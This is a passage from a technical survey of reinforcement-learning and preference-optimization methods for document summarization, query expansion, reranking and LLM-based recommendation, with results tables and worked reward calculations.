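In the document expansion test, FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters wrote five queries for each document, and the team searched the expanded documents with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. If RLCF works as intended, it should help most in collections whose documents closely resemble each other. The table gives NDCG@10 for the seven datasets, ordered by the average similarity between their documents.

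| Dataset | Average similarity | BM25 alone | With queries, before RLCF | With queries, after RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 1.21 | 0.666 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| NFCorpus | 1.26 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.320 |
| FiQA | 1.27 | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| SCIDOCS | 1.29 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| ArguAna | 1.32 | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 |
| Touché | 1.39 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.49 | 0.456 | 0.563 | 0.582 |

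The three datasets with the most similar documents gained between 0.009 and 0.019 from RLCF. Of the other four, none gained more than 0.006 and NFCorpus lost 0.005. This pattern fits the proposed mechanism, though seven datasets are few. BM25 had no part in the training, so the models had learned more than how to score well with Contriever.

In data augmentation, a vague query can harm the dense retriever, which learns to match each query with its own document and treat the other documents in the batch as negatives. For example, FLAN-T5 wrote "What is the temperature at 9am?" for one weather report when another report also answered the question, so training could push the retriever away from a correct document. The smallest FLAN-T5 often wrote some version of "What is the main idea of this document?", which could be asked of any document.

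RLCF raised the average NDCG@10 on eleven datasets from 0.219 to 0.245, whereas RLAIF and RLCD barely changed it. RLCF also had the best score on every dataset. This is the strongest result in the revised paper, but the retrievers were weak. Plain BM25 beat the retriever trained with RLCF queries on five of the seven datasets that also appear in the expansion test. On SciFact, for example, BM25 scored 0.666 and the retriever scored 0.379.

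The first version used a stronger setup, in which an 11-billion-parameter model wrote queries from a few examples. RLCF raised the average over eight datasets only from 0.425 to 0.433. Recall@100, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results, fell slightly on two fact-checking datasets. On MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, RLCF raised the average reciprocal rank from 0.229 to 0.233 with the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.231 to 0.234 with the 11-billion-parameter one. The smaller model with RLCF thus did better than the larger one without it, although all these differences are small.

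### Blind spots and unimportant details

RLCF can only reward differences that the encoder detects. If the encoder gives "shares rose 2%" and "shares fell 2%" almost the same embedding, a summary gains little reward by getting the direction right. The team also cut every document after 512 tokens, so later differences did not affect the reward. The BM25 results show that some of what the models learned carries over to another retriever, but neither paper tests a second encoder as the source of the reward.

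A detail can also be distinctive without being important. One of four reports on a fall in stock prices may mention a storm that closed an office, and a summary that includes the storm will probably retrieve that report. The reward and Rouge-diff both favor including it, even if readers want to know why prices fell. The human evaluation partly addresses this because, under its guidelines, points had to be critical as well as unique. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often their models chose trivial details.

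Another limit is that the trained model still summarizes one document at a time, without seeing the other search results. It can learn that causes, names and figures usually distinguish one report from another, but it cannot know that all ten reports in today's results give the same cause. A developer could put the neighboring documents in the prompt, but this would make the input much longer. The team's baselines do not include this option, so the experiments do not show how much of the benefit a good prompt could provide.

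### Rewarding a summary for the ranking it produces

RLCF does not use a query, so it cannot identify which differences matter to the person searching. *SumRank* (Feng, Liu and Dou, 2026) gives the summarizer the query and rewards it for its effect on the final ranking. The summaries go to a listwise reranker, a language model that orders many candidates at once. Such a reranker is slow and less accurate when each candidate is a full web page, so SumRank first reduces each page to a short summary for the query.

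Training has three stages. First, Qwen2.5-72B writes 40,000 example summaries, and smaller models with 3 or 7 billion parameters learn to imitate them. Next, Feng and colleagues build a list of ten candidate documents for each of 2,500 queries, with both relevant and irrelevant documents in every list. The trained summarizer writes one summary for each candidate.

The last stage is GRPO. The model writes eight new summaries of one target document from the list. Each takes a turn in the list while the other nine summaries stay fixed, and Qwen2.5-72B reranks the result. The reward for a summary $y$ depends on the NDCG@10 of the new ranking and on whether the target document is relevant:

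$$r(y) = \begin{cases} \text{NDCG@10} & \text{if the document is relevant} \\ 1 & \text{if it is irrelevant and } y \text{ rejects it} \\ \text{NDCG@10} - 0.25 & \text{if it is irrelevant and } y \text{ does not reject it} \end{cases}$$

To reject a document, the model writes "No relevant information found" or a close variant. Suppose the list has one relevant document. A summary that moves it to first place earns a reward of 1.00, and one that leaves it second earns 0.63. Rejecting an irrelevant document earns 1.00. Summarizing an irrelevant document instead earns 0.75 if the relevant document still ranks first and 0.38 if the relevant document drops to second.

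The penalty of 0.25 mainly breaks ties. When the reranker puts the relevant document first either way, a rejection and an ordinary summary would both earn 1.00 without the penalty, and GRPO would have no difference to learn from. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages in that case, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of the eight summaries are rejections, they each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.25 or 0.5.

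In the tests, BM25 retrieved 100 documents per query and Qwen2.5-32B reranked them. The table shows the average NDCG@10 on five web search test sets from the TREC Deep Learning tracks and on five datasets from other sources, mostly BEIR.

| What the reranker read | TREC | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BM25 order) | 0.430 | 0.483 |
| First 128 tokens of each document | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| First 512 tokens of each document | 0.551 | 0.537 |
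| Summaries by BART, an older summarization model | 0.550 | 0.513 |
| Summaries by Qwen2.5-7B without further training | 0.527 | 0.550 |
| SumRank summaries, 3 billion parameters | 0.568 | 0.580 |
| SumRank summaries, 7 billion parameters | 0.573 | 0.590 |

On web pages, which tend to put the main points first, SumRank gained only 0.016 to 0.021 over cutting each page after 128 tokens. The reward accounts for this gain, since the smaller model scored 0.549 without the GRPO stage, slightly below the cut pages, and 0.559 without the imitation stage.

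The competing texts mattered as much as the reward. When the other nine candidates in the training list were cut-off pages instead of summaries, the final score was again 0.549, so GRPO added nothing. Rewriting the nine summaries after every pass through the data also lowered the score, to 0.563, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the loss of a stable standard of comparison.

The gains were larger outside web search. On the three biomedical and scientific datasets, the more likely reason is that SumRank removes irrelevant text. Feng and colleagues instead explain that cutting a document loses evidence deep in the text, for example in biomedical documents. That cannot be the main reason on these datasets, because the average document has only about 350 tokens and mostly fits within the 512-token limit. On SciFact, reranking the first 512 tokens scored lower than BM25 (0.653 compared with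 0.679), while the larger SumRank model scored 0.729.

On the TREC sets, the larger SumRank model rejected 88% of the candidate documents, so the reranker received summaries of only the remaining 12%. The summarizer therefore makes many of the relevance judgments. For a query about how to check whether someone has a restraining order, SumRank rejected a page about getting an order against a neighbor, which the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had summarized fluently. But if SumRank rejects a relevant page, the reranker has no text with which to correct the mistake, and Feng and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

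They also removed the prompt's instruction to reject irrelevant documents, and the larger model still rejected 85% of them. They conclude that it learned to do this from the ranking reward. It could also have learned this in the imitation stage, because the teacher model wrote its examples under the same instruction.

### Distinctiveness or relevance

RLCF and SumRank both judge a summary by a ranking that involves other documents, but they treat repeated text in nearly opposite ways. Under RLCF, the worst thing a model can do is give many documents the same text. SumRank's reward encourages this, and SumRank does it for seven out of eight web pages.

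Using a query keeps SumRank's reward from favoring unimportant details. For example, mentioning the storm will not move a report up the list when someone asks why prices fell. However, SumRank needs queries with relevance labels for training, whereas RLCF needs only a collection of documents. SumRank's reward also takes more compute, because a 72-billion-parameter model must rerank the list for every sampled summary. After training, SumRank has to write new summaries for each search, while an RLCF model can summarize each document once and store the result. Feng and colleagues found that SumRank still took less time overall than reranking the first 512 tokens of each page.

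SumRank's summaries may also suit Qwen2.5 models better than others, because the training and test rerankers both belong to that family, though they differ in size. No person rated the summaries. They average 100 to 180 tokens when the larger model does not reject a page, which is long for a results list.

SumRank does not replace RLCF for a list of similar documents. NDCG stays the same when two equally relevant documents swap places, so SumRank's reward does not train the model to show how they differ. If three reports all explain the fall in stock prices, three nearly identical summaries can receive the maximum reward.

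## Rewards for rewriting queries and ranking documents

RLCF and SumRank reward a model for how it describes documents. Searches also fail because of poor queries, and better queries are easy to reward once a collection has relevance labels. A developer runs each rewritten query through the search engine and checks where the documents labeled relevant rank, so no person or judging model has to rate the rewrite itself. Wang and colleagues used the resulting NDCG as a reward, and Yoon and colleagues used the position of the correct passage to choose between rewrites.

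Much of the later work concerns query expansion, in which a model adds text to the user's query instead of replacing it. The added text is usually a short passage that tries to answer the query. Even when its answer is wrong, the passage tends to share more words with a relevant document than the query does.

### From two searches to a preference pair

Li and Zhou (2026), in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, aim to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write query expansions nearly as useful as those of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 writes two passages for each training query, one from a plain instruction and one after reading four examples. Qwen3-4B first learns to imitate both passages through SFT. BM25 then searches with each passage added to the query, and the passage with the higher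 NDCG@10 becomes the preferred output for DPO. Li and Zhou drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.01.

Suppose the query is "how long does an ITIN take", which asks about a US taxpayer number, and one passage in the collection has a relevance label. The first expansion discusses tax forms in general, and the labeled passage ranks seventh, for an NDCG@10 of $1/\log_2 8 = 0.33$. The second expansion says the tax authority sends a letter within six weeks, and the labeled passage ranks second, for an NDCG@10 of $1/\log_2 3 = 0.63$. The difference of 0.30 exceeds the margin, so the second expansion becomes $y_w$ and the first becomes $y_l$.

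SFT has made both expansions more probable. Suppose it raised the log-probability of the preferred one by 6 and that of the rejected one by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Li and Zhou use, the DPO loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(0.05 \times (6-10)) \approx 0.80$. If further training swapped the two increases, the loss would fall to 0.60. Both increases are measured from the original Qwen3-4B because Li and Zhou use it as the reference model, rather than the usual choice of the model after SFT.

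DPO uses only which expansion won, so moving the labeled passage from tenth place to ninth counts as much as moving it from tenth to first. A margin of 0.01 filters out little besides ties. The English training queries come from MS MARCO, where most queries have a single labeled passage, and for these the smallest nonzero difference in NDCG@10 is 0.012, between ninth and tenth place. A margin of 0.05 would also remove pairs in which the passage moved by one place between fourth and tenth. Li and Zhou tried four margins from 0.005 to 0.1 on the TREC 2019 test set. NDCG@10 stayed above 0.65 with all of them and was highest, at 0.654, with a margin of 0.01, but the differences are too small to be meaningful on 43 queries.

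Ties are a bigger problem than the margin. When neither expansion brings the labeled passage into the top ten, both score zero and the pair drops out of the training data, so the hardest queries provide no training signal for DPO.

The table gives NDCG@10 with BM25 and with BGE, a strong dense retriever. The Chinese test set, MIRACL-zh, searches Wikipedia.

| Source of the expansions | BM25, TREC 2019 | BM25, TREC 2020 | BM25, TREC 2021 | BM25, Chinese | BGE, TREC 2019 | BGE, TREC 2020 |
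|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 0.506 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.180 | 0.702 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.519 | 0.330 | 0.668 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT only | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.527 | 0.325 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO only | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.326 | 0.689 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT and DPO | 0.654 | 0.592 | 0.563 | 0.337 | 0.723 | 0.706 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.378 | – | – |
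| DeepSeek, four examples | 0.705 | 0.659 | 0.538 | 0.384 | – | – |

With BM25, most of the improvement comes from having any expansion at all. The DPO stage raised the SFT model's scores by between 0.012 and 0.036, and the difference was statistically significant only on TREC 2021. BGE handles short queries well, and the untrained expansions made its results worse. After both stages of training, the expansions helped, though the gain over plain BGE was significant only on TREC 2020.

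Li and Zhou say that the small model reaches about 97% of the large one's score on TREC 2019, which is true when the large model is DeepSeek without examples. The figure is 93% against DeepSeek with examples, and 88% on the Chinese set. The practical reason to use the small model is speed, since it needs about 0.1 seconds per query, while a call to DeepSeek's online service took nearly 5 seconds.

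### ExpandR and its two rewards

Running two searches for every training query is practical, but a developer who wants to compare dozens of expansions may prefer a method that takes less compute. *ExpandR* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores expansions without searching the collection. Llama-3-8B writes 32 expansions of each query. The retriever then uses the relevant document $d^*$ as the query and ranks the 32 expansions by their similarity to it. The most similar expansion earns a reward of 1, the next earns 1/2, and so on.

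A second reward uses the language model's own answer. The model reads the query together with the relevant document and writes a short answer $y$, and the retriever ranks the expansions again by their similarity to $y$. The total reward for an expansion $e$ is

$$R(e) = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } e \text{ by similarity to } d^*} + \frac{1}{\text{rank of } e \text{ by similarity to } y}$$

The ITIN query is Yao and colleagues' own example. One expansion ranks first by similarity to the document and third by similarity to the answer, and earns a reward of 1.33. Another ranks fifth by similarity to the document and first by similarity to the answer, and earns 1.20. An expansion about an immigration petition comes last, and DPO trains the model to prefer the expansion that earned 1.33 over it.

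*LLM-QE* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, explains better how the answer reward limits reward hacking. Models trained on the document reward alone learned to add redundant words related to the document, and they wrote the longest expansions. Adding the answer reward made the expansions much shorter.

ExpandR also trains the retriever on the expanded queries, and at search time it averages the embeddings of the query and the expansion. On 15 datasets and with three different retrievers, it scored on average 0.058 higher in NDCG@10 than the same retrievers trained on the original queries. Tests on eight of the datasets separate the parts of this gain for two of the retrievers:

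| Queries used with the trained retriever | Contriever | AnchorDR |
|---|---|---|
| Original queries | 0.462 | 0.474 |
| Expansions without DPO | 0.515 | 0.531 |
| Expansions after DPO, answer reward only | 0.529 | 0.557 |
| Expansions after DPO, document reward only | 0.532 | 0.563 |
| Expansions after DPO, both rewards | 0.543 | 0.573 |

More than half of the gain came from expansions that Llama could already write before DPO. Either reward alone produced at least half of the further gain from DPO, so the two rewards overlap considerably. This overlap is expected because the model writes its answer from the same relevant document, and both rewards use the retriever's rankings.

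The shortcut compares the 32 expansions with each other only on their similarity to the right document, and the reward ignores all other documents. The expansion closest to the right document can still be closer to a dozen wrong ones. Running a real search, as Li and Zhou's method does, would reveal this.

### Rewriting documents together with queries

A query and a relevant document can fail to match even after a model has expanded one of them well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, give the example of the query "carcinogens" and a document about polonium-210. A model trained to expand only queries added sensible words such as "DNA" and "genetic mutation", and one trained to expand only documents added "radiation" and "radioactivity", but none of these words produced a match. A model trained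 to expand both added "radiation" and "risk" to the query and the document, and BM25 found the document.

Joint training makes the reward harder to compute, since the value of a rewritten query depends on how the model has rewritten every document. With eight versions of each of ten documents, there are more than a billion possible collections. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the reward by sampling. Each training batch contains queries, documents relevant to them and randomly chosen irrelevant documents. The program picks one version of each document at random, ranks the documents for every version of every query, and records the NDCG. It repeats this with new random picks, and each version's reward is the average NDCG of the rankings that used it.

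GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the noise from this sampling. If two equally good versions of a document happen to get rewards of 0.501 and 0.499, their advantages become 1 and −1. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but leave out the division. They also rescale the advantages so that the many irrelevant documents do not dominate training. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this gave an NDCG@10 of 0.403 with BM25, while the alternatives they tried reached at most 0.376.

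| What Qwen2.5-7B rewrote (NFCorpus) | BM25 | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.343 | 0.368 |
| Queries and documents, untrained | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| Queries, trained | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| Documents, trained | 0.372 | 0.373 |
| Queries and documents, trained separately | 0.388 | 0.372 |
| Queries and documents, trained together | 0.403 | 0.384 |

Joint training clearly helps with BM25, which matches texts only when they share words. A dense retriever such as BGE can already connect "radioactivity" with "radiation", and with BGE joint training gained only 0.005 over rewriting queries alone. The method also requires the model to rewrite the whole collection before any search, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for difficult subjects with fairly small collections. Another weakness is that the irrelevant documents are chosen at random, so they rarely resemble the relevant ones as closely as competing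 results in a real search do.

### One retriever, one label, one reading of the query

A reward from a retriever teaches the model what works for that retriever, which may not work for another retriever or for the user. Yao and colleagues tested this indirectly with BGE, which they had not used in training. They compared BGE's similarity scores for documents given the original query with its scores given the expansion. The two sets of scores agreed least when the model had trained on the document reward alone and most when it had trained on the answer reward alone. Yao and colleagues conclude that the extra content helped Contriever but would hurt retrieval with BGE. This inference is plausible, but they compared only similarity scores, not the quality of the results.

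Training with a dense retriever may also tie the model to the subject of its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained with BM25 on one dataset, the model's rewrites also beat the untrained model's on the other two. When they trained with BGE on NFCorpus, the score on FiQA, a set of financial questions, fell from the untrained model's 0.383 to 0.371, while the original queries scored 0.391. Li and Zhou report gains with BGE but do not say which retriever they used to build the preference pairs for that test. If it was BM25, the gains would be good evidence of transfer between retrievers.

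Missing labels also distort the reward. Assessors read only a small part of a large collection, and MS MARCO usually marks one passage per query. If an expansion brings up a better passage that nobody has labeled, the labeled one moves down and the reward falls. Some of these errors cancel out over many queries, but not if the labeled passages have something in common. For example, if an old search engine found them, the model learns to favor whatever that engine favored.

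The label also fixes one meaning for an ambiguous query. "Radiation" is a good addition to "carcinogens" if the relevant document concerns polonium, but someone worried about grilled meat would get worse results. Developers limit this drift by combining the expansion with the original query. Li and Zhou repeat the query five times before the expansion so that its words keep their weight in BM25, and ExpandR's averaging gives the query half the weight. Still, on Quora, where the task is to find another question with the same meaning, AnchorDR had an NDCG@10 of 0.793 when trained with ExpandR, compared with 0.851 when trained on the original queries. A passage that answers a question is probably less similar to a second question than the original wording is.

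### Training the retriever itself

A developer can train a language model to be the retriever instead of adapting queries to an existing one. A generative retriever reads a query and writes the ID of a relevant document, token by token, much as a generative recommender writes the ID of an item. The ranking depends on comparing the complete ID of a relevant document with that of an irrelevant one, but SFT does not make this comparison directly.

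*Lightweight and Direct Document Relevance Optimization for Generative Information Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke, 2025) adds a training stage, DDRO, that teaches a generative retrieval model to rank documents. DDRO applies the DPO loss with the query as the prompt, the ID of a labeled relevant document as the preferred output and the ID of another document as the rejected one. DPO can compare the two documents because both IDs are outputs for the same query. The rejected documents come from the first 1,000 BM25 results, in roughly equal shares from the top 100, the next 400 and the last 500. This mixes hard negatives with easy ones, but some of the unlabeled documents in the top 100 are probably relevant, and DDRO trains the model to rank them lower.

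Mekonnen and colleagues present DDRO as a simpler alternative to GenRRL, an earlier method that trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. They report that DDRO's reciprocal rank is 7.4% higher than GenRRL's on MS MARCO and 19.9% higher on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. The table gives the average reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten results, for IDs built from web addresses and titles and for IDs made of codes computed from the text.

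| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GenRRL, best version | 0.466 | 0.463 |
| Addresses and titles, SFT only | 0.492 | 0.443 |
| Addresses and titles, with DDRO | 0.501 | 0.460 |
| Codes, SFT only | 0.448 | 0.505 |
| Codes, with DDRO | 0.458 | 0.555 |

The choice of ID mattered at least as much as the loss. On both datasets, the better kind of ID had already beaten GenRRL before the preference stage. The headline gains are therefore weak evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning, especially as GenRRL's scores come from its own paper. GenRRL also had the relevant document in its top ten more often. The comparison with SFT alone is more informative. The preference stage added a statistically significant 0.050 on Natural Questions with codes and a non-significant 0.009 on MS MARCO with addresses and titles.

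### Relevant documents and useful documents

All these rewards are based on the assumption that a good ranking puts relevant documents first. That suits a person who reads a results list and judges each document. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model reads the top documents and writes an answer, a document can be relevant to the topic without improving the answer.

For the ITIN query, an assessor might well grade a page that explains what an ITIN is and who needs one as relevant, even though it does not say how long the process takes. The candidates might also include two copies of a passage that gives the wait as six weeks, and another passage that says the wait is longer in tax season. If all three have the same relevance grade, NDCG is the same in any order. But a model that reads only the first two documents gets a more complete answer from one copy and the tax-season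 passage than from both copies. A document's usefulness therefore depends partly on which other documents the model reads, and also on what the model already knows.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, train a reranker to favor useful documents. Their method, ReRanking Preference Optimization (RRPO), treats ranking as a series of decisions, each selecting a document. They chose this step-by-step formulation to capture the combined value of a set of documents. The reward comes from a frozen answering model's (the "reader's") feedback on the selected documents. Unlike SumRank, RRPO needs no relevance labels.

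Wu and colleagues report that RRPO clearly outperforms strong rerankers on question-answering tasks that depend on outside knowledge, including RankZephyr, a reranker that orders whole lists of documents. They also report that RRPO works with query expansion and is robust to errors in the model that supplies the feedback.

RRPO depends on a reader instead of labels. The best ranking may differ between readers, because a weak reader may need a passage that states the answer outright, while a stronger one can combine two passages that each contain half of it. Wu and colleagues found that their reranker also helped other readers, such as GPT-4o, which suggests that much of what it learned is not specific to the reader used in training. Answer quality is still only an indirect measure of document quality. If the reader can say how long an ITIN takes without the documents, it may answer correctly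 whatever it reads, and every ranking then earns the same reward.

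## Preference optimization for recommendation with many rejected items

DPO learns from pairs of one preferred and one rejected output. A recommender system instead has one or a few items that a user chose and thousands of others in the catalog that the user did not. SFT on the chosen items ignores the rest of the catalog. A single DPO pair teaches the model to rank the chosen item above one other item, but a good recommendation has to outrank nearly all the other items.

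The earlier *TALLRec* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a user's liked and disliked items and asked whether the user would enjoy a new one. Later methods instead rank the chosen item against negatives, which they usually draw at random from items the user has not interacted with.

### One chosen item against several negatives

*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan et al., 2024) introduced S-DPO, which extends DPO to several rejected items at once. The prompt $x$ contains a user's history and a list of candidate items, and the model writes the title of one candidate.

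The derivation starts from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, an item's chance of coming next is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Nobody knows how the user would order the negatives, so Chen, Tan and colleagues add up the probabilities of every ranking that puts the chosen item $e_p$ first. The sum is simply the probability that $e_p$ wins the first choice:

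$$P(e_p \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{r(x,e_p)}}{e^{r(x,e_p)} + \sum_{d} e^{r(x,e_d)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the negatives $e_d$. Substituting DPO's implied reward, $\gamma(e|x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e|x)}{\pi_{ref}(e|x)}$, for $r$ gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{S\text{-}DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\log\sum_{d}\exp\big(\gamma(e_d|x)-\gamma(e_p|x)\big)\right)\right]$$

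This is the contrastive loss that Jin and colleagues later used for chat, written differently. With only one negative, the inner logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the DPO loss.

Suppose a user who likes science fiction chose *Arrival*, and the three negatives are *Interstellar*, *Notting Hill* and *Frozen*. Chen, Tan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so $e^{\gamma}$ is the ratio of a film's current probability to its probability under the reference model. In this example, the four films' ratios add up to 4, and each negative's weight in the gradient is its ratio divided by that total.

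| Title | Current probability relative to the reference | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| *Arrival* (chosen) | 2.0 | 0.500, upward |
| *Interstellar* | 1.5 | 0.375, downward |
| *Notting Hill* | 0.4 | 0.100, downward |
| *Frozen* | 0.1 | 0.025, downward |

*Interstellar*, the hardest negative, gets 75% of the downward weight. Three separate DPO pairs would also give it the most weight, but 67%, so S-DPO only strengthens a tendency that DPO already has. A negative also counts as hard only if its probability has risen relative to the reference model. When training begins, every ratio is 1, so *Frozen* gets as much weight as *Interstellar*, even if the model gives *Interstellar* a much higher probability.

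Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO on films (MovieLens), books (Goodreads) and music (LastFM). They measured the hit rate at 1, the share of cases in which the model's single recommendation is the item the user chose next. The baselines included TALLRec, three conventional sequence models and LLaRA, a fine-tuned language model that also receives item representations from a conventional recommender. S-DPO outscored LLaRA, the best baseline, by 0.526 to 0.474 on MovieLens (a relative gain of 11%), 0.661 to 0.529 on Goodreads (25%) and 0.663 to 0.451 on LastFM (47%).

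Much of this gain does not depend on having several negatives:

| Training after SFT | MovieLens | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 0.495 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 0.495 | 0.663 | 0.641 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 0.526 | 0.666 | 0.648 |

Ordinary DPO already beat LLaRA on all three datasets. With the same three negatives, S-DPO scored less than 0.01 higher than DPO on Goodreads and LastFM. The gap on MovieLens was larger but probably amounts to three of 95 test cases, since the language models' scores there all correspond to whole numbers out of 95. S-DPO saves computation by processing the chosen title once for all the negatives instead of once per pair. On LastFM, its score kept improving up to 15 negatives, the most tested.

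### Borrowing negatives from similar users

Using more negatives takes more memory because the model has to compute the probability of every title for every user. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu et al., 2025) reduces the memory needed by reusing probabilities. Its method, NAPO, uses SASRec, a small conventional recommender, to find the users most similar to each user in the same training batch, then adds their negatives to that user's own. With three sampled negatives per user, each chosen item is then compared with 33 negatives.

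NAPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin $\delta$ by which the chosen item has to win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NAPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\pi_\theta(e_p|x) - \log\sum_{d}\pi_\theta(e_d|x_d)^{\beta} - \delta\right)\right]$$

Here $x_d$ is the prompt for which the model computed the negative's probability. For a borrowed negative, this is another user's prompt. To set the margin for each batch, SASRec estimates each negative's relevance to the user, and a low estimate counts as high confidence that the user does not want the item. The margin grows when the batch's average confidence is above its recent level and shrinks when it is below.

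| Hit rate at 1 | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 0.666 | 0.645 |
| S-DPO with borrowed negatives | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| NAPO without borrowed negatives | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| NAPO with a fixed margin | 0.724 | 0.680 |
| NAPO | 0.746 | 0.696 |

Borrowing negatives accounts for most of the improvement, and it helps S-DPO almost as much. On Steam, a dataset of video games, NAPO scored 0.822 and S-DPO 0.670. The gains are large, but the method's theoretical basis is weak. DPO's derivation requires all outputs to share a prompt, but NAPO compares the probability of *Arrival* for one user with the probability of *Frozen* for another. The gradient then lowers the probability of *Frozen* for the other user, and affects the first user only to the extent that the model generalizes between them.

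### Several chosen items at once

A user who gave five films the top rating has not ranked them against each other. S-DPO can learn from only one of them at a time. The Plackett–Luce model can handle all five, but the exact loss has to sum over all 120 orders in which they could occupy the top five places. For ten films, it has to sum over more than 3.6 million.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace this sum with an easier calculation. Imagine drawing $k$ items from the candidates, with replacement, where $k$ is the number of chosen items and each item's chance is proportional to its weight $w = e^{\gamma}$. Mult-DPO maximizes the probability that the draws contain every chosen item exactly once. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one user is

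$$\mathcal{L}_{Mult\text{-}DPO} = -\sum_{p}\gamma(e_p|x) + k\log\sum_{e}e^{\gamma(e|x)}$$

where $p$ runs over the chosen items and $e$ over all the candidates. Suppose two chosen films have weights of 3 and 1, and the negatives have a combined weight of 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the two films take the top places with probability $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{4} = 0.45$. The easier calculation gives $2\cdot\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{5} = 0.24$. It never gives a higher probability than the exact one, so lowering the Mult-DPO loss also lowers a ceiling on the exact loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between the losses is at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$, where $A$ is the total weight of the chosen items and $B$ that of the negatives. This guarantee weakens as the model learns to separate the two, unless the negatives become harder. The approximation also makes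 the chosen items compete, since each appears in the sum that the others have to beat, and this pushes their weights towards equality.

Zhu and colleagues ranked the full catalog instead of a short list of candidates. Besides Goodreads and MovieLens, they used Reddit-V2, a set of conversations in which people ask for recommendations. The suggestions of several Reddit users count as correct. The table gives NDCG@5 for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. BIGRec uses only SFT, and LiPO sums ordinary DPO losses over all pairs of a chosen item and a negative.

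| Method | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| LiPO | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so Mult-DPO's advantage over LiPO is clear on Reddit-V2 but not on Goodreads. On MovieLens, Mult-DPO only matches BIGRec at this cutoff but is ahead at NDCG@20 (0.130 vs. 0.118).

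Among the older methods, DPO scored below BIGRec on all three datasets, and S-DPO scored below it on two. These results likely differ from the earlier ones because the task is larger. Training against a few random negatives may be enough for picking from a short list, but a full catalog contains thousands of items that the loss never compared with the chosen one.

### From single items to whole lists

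All these losses score items one at a time, but users normally see a list, and some qualities belong only to the whole list. Five sequels can each be a plausible recommendation and still make a monotonous list. One remedy is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates $N$ lists and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This takes $N$ times as much computation, and if the score is NDCG, a live system cannot use the method because computing NDCG requires knowing what the user will choose next.

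Best-of-N alignment therefore trains the model to write, in one attempt, the kind of list that would be the best of $N$ samples. Developers sample lists from a frozen reference model and reward a new list with $(N-1)\log F$, where $F$ is the share of the reference lists that it beats. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Best-of-N*, identify two weaknesses in this fixed target. Every list that beats all the reference lists has $F = 1$ and earns zero, the highest possible reward, so the reward cannot distinguish the better lists among them. Differences in reward also shrink as the model approaches that point, and training stalls.

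Their method, BLADE, adds the model's latest lists to the comparison:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{n_{ref} + \tau\, n_{new}}{M + \tau G}$$

The list beats $n_{ref}$ of the $M$ reference lists and $n_{new}$ of the $G$ lists that the model has just written for the same user. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the new lists count. Suppose there are 128 reference lists and 16 new ones, and $\tau$ is 0.5. Two lists beat all the reference lists, but one beats 15 of the new lists and the other beats 7. The fixed target gives both an $F$ of 1, while BLADE gives them 0.996 and 0.967. BLADE trains with GRPO, which already enlarges small differences in reward but cannot separate lists that tie, so breaking ties is probably BLADE's main contribution.

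With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, BLADE reached an NDCG@5 of 0.041 on a dataset of music CDs, 23% higher than the 0.033 reached with the fixed target. On Steam and Goodreads, the gains were 2% and 5%. The main comparison does not include GRPO with plain NDCG as the reward, although that reward would also distinguish lists that beat the whole reference set.

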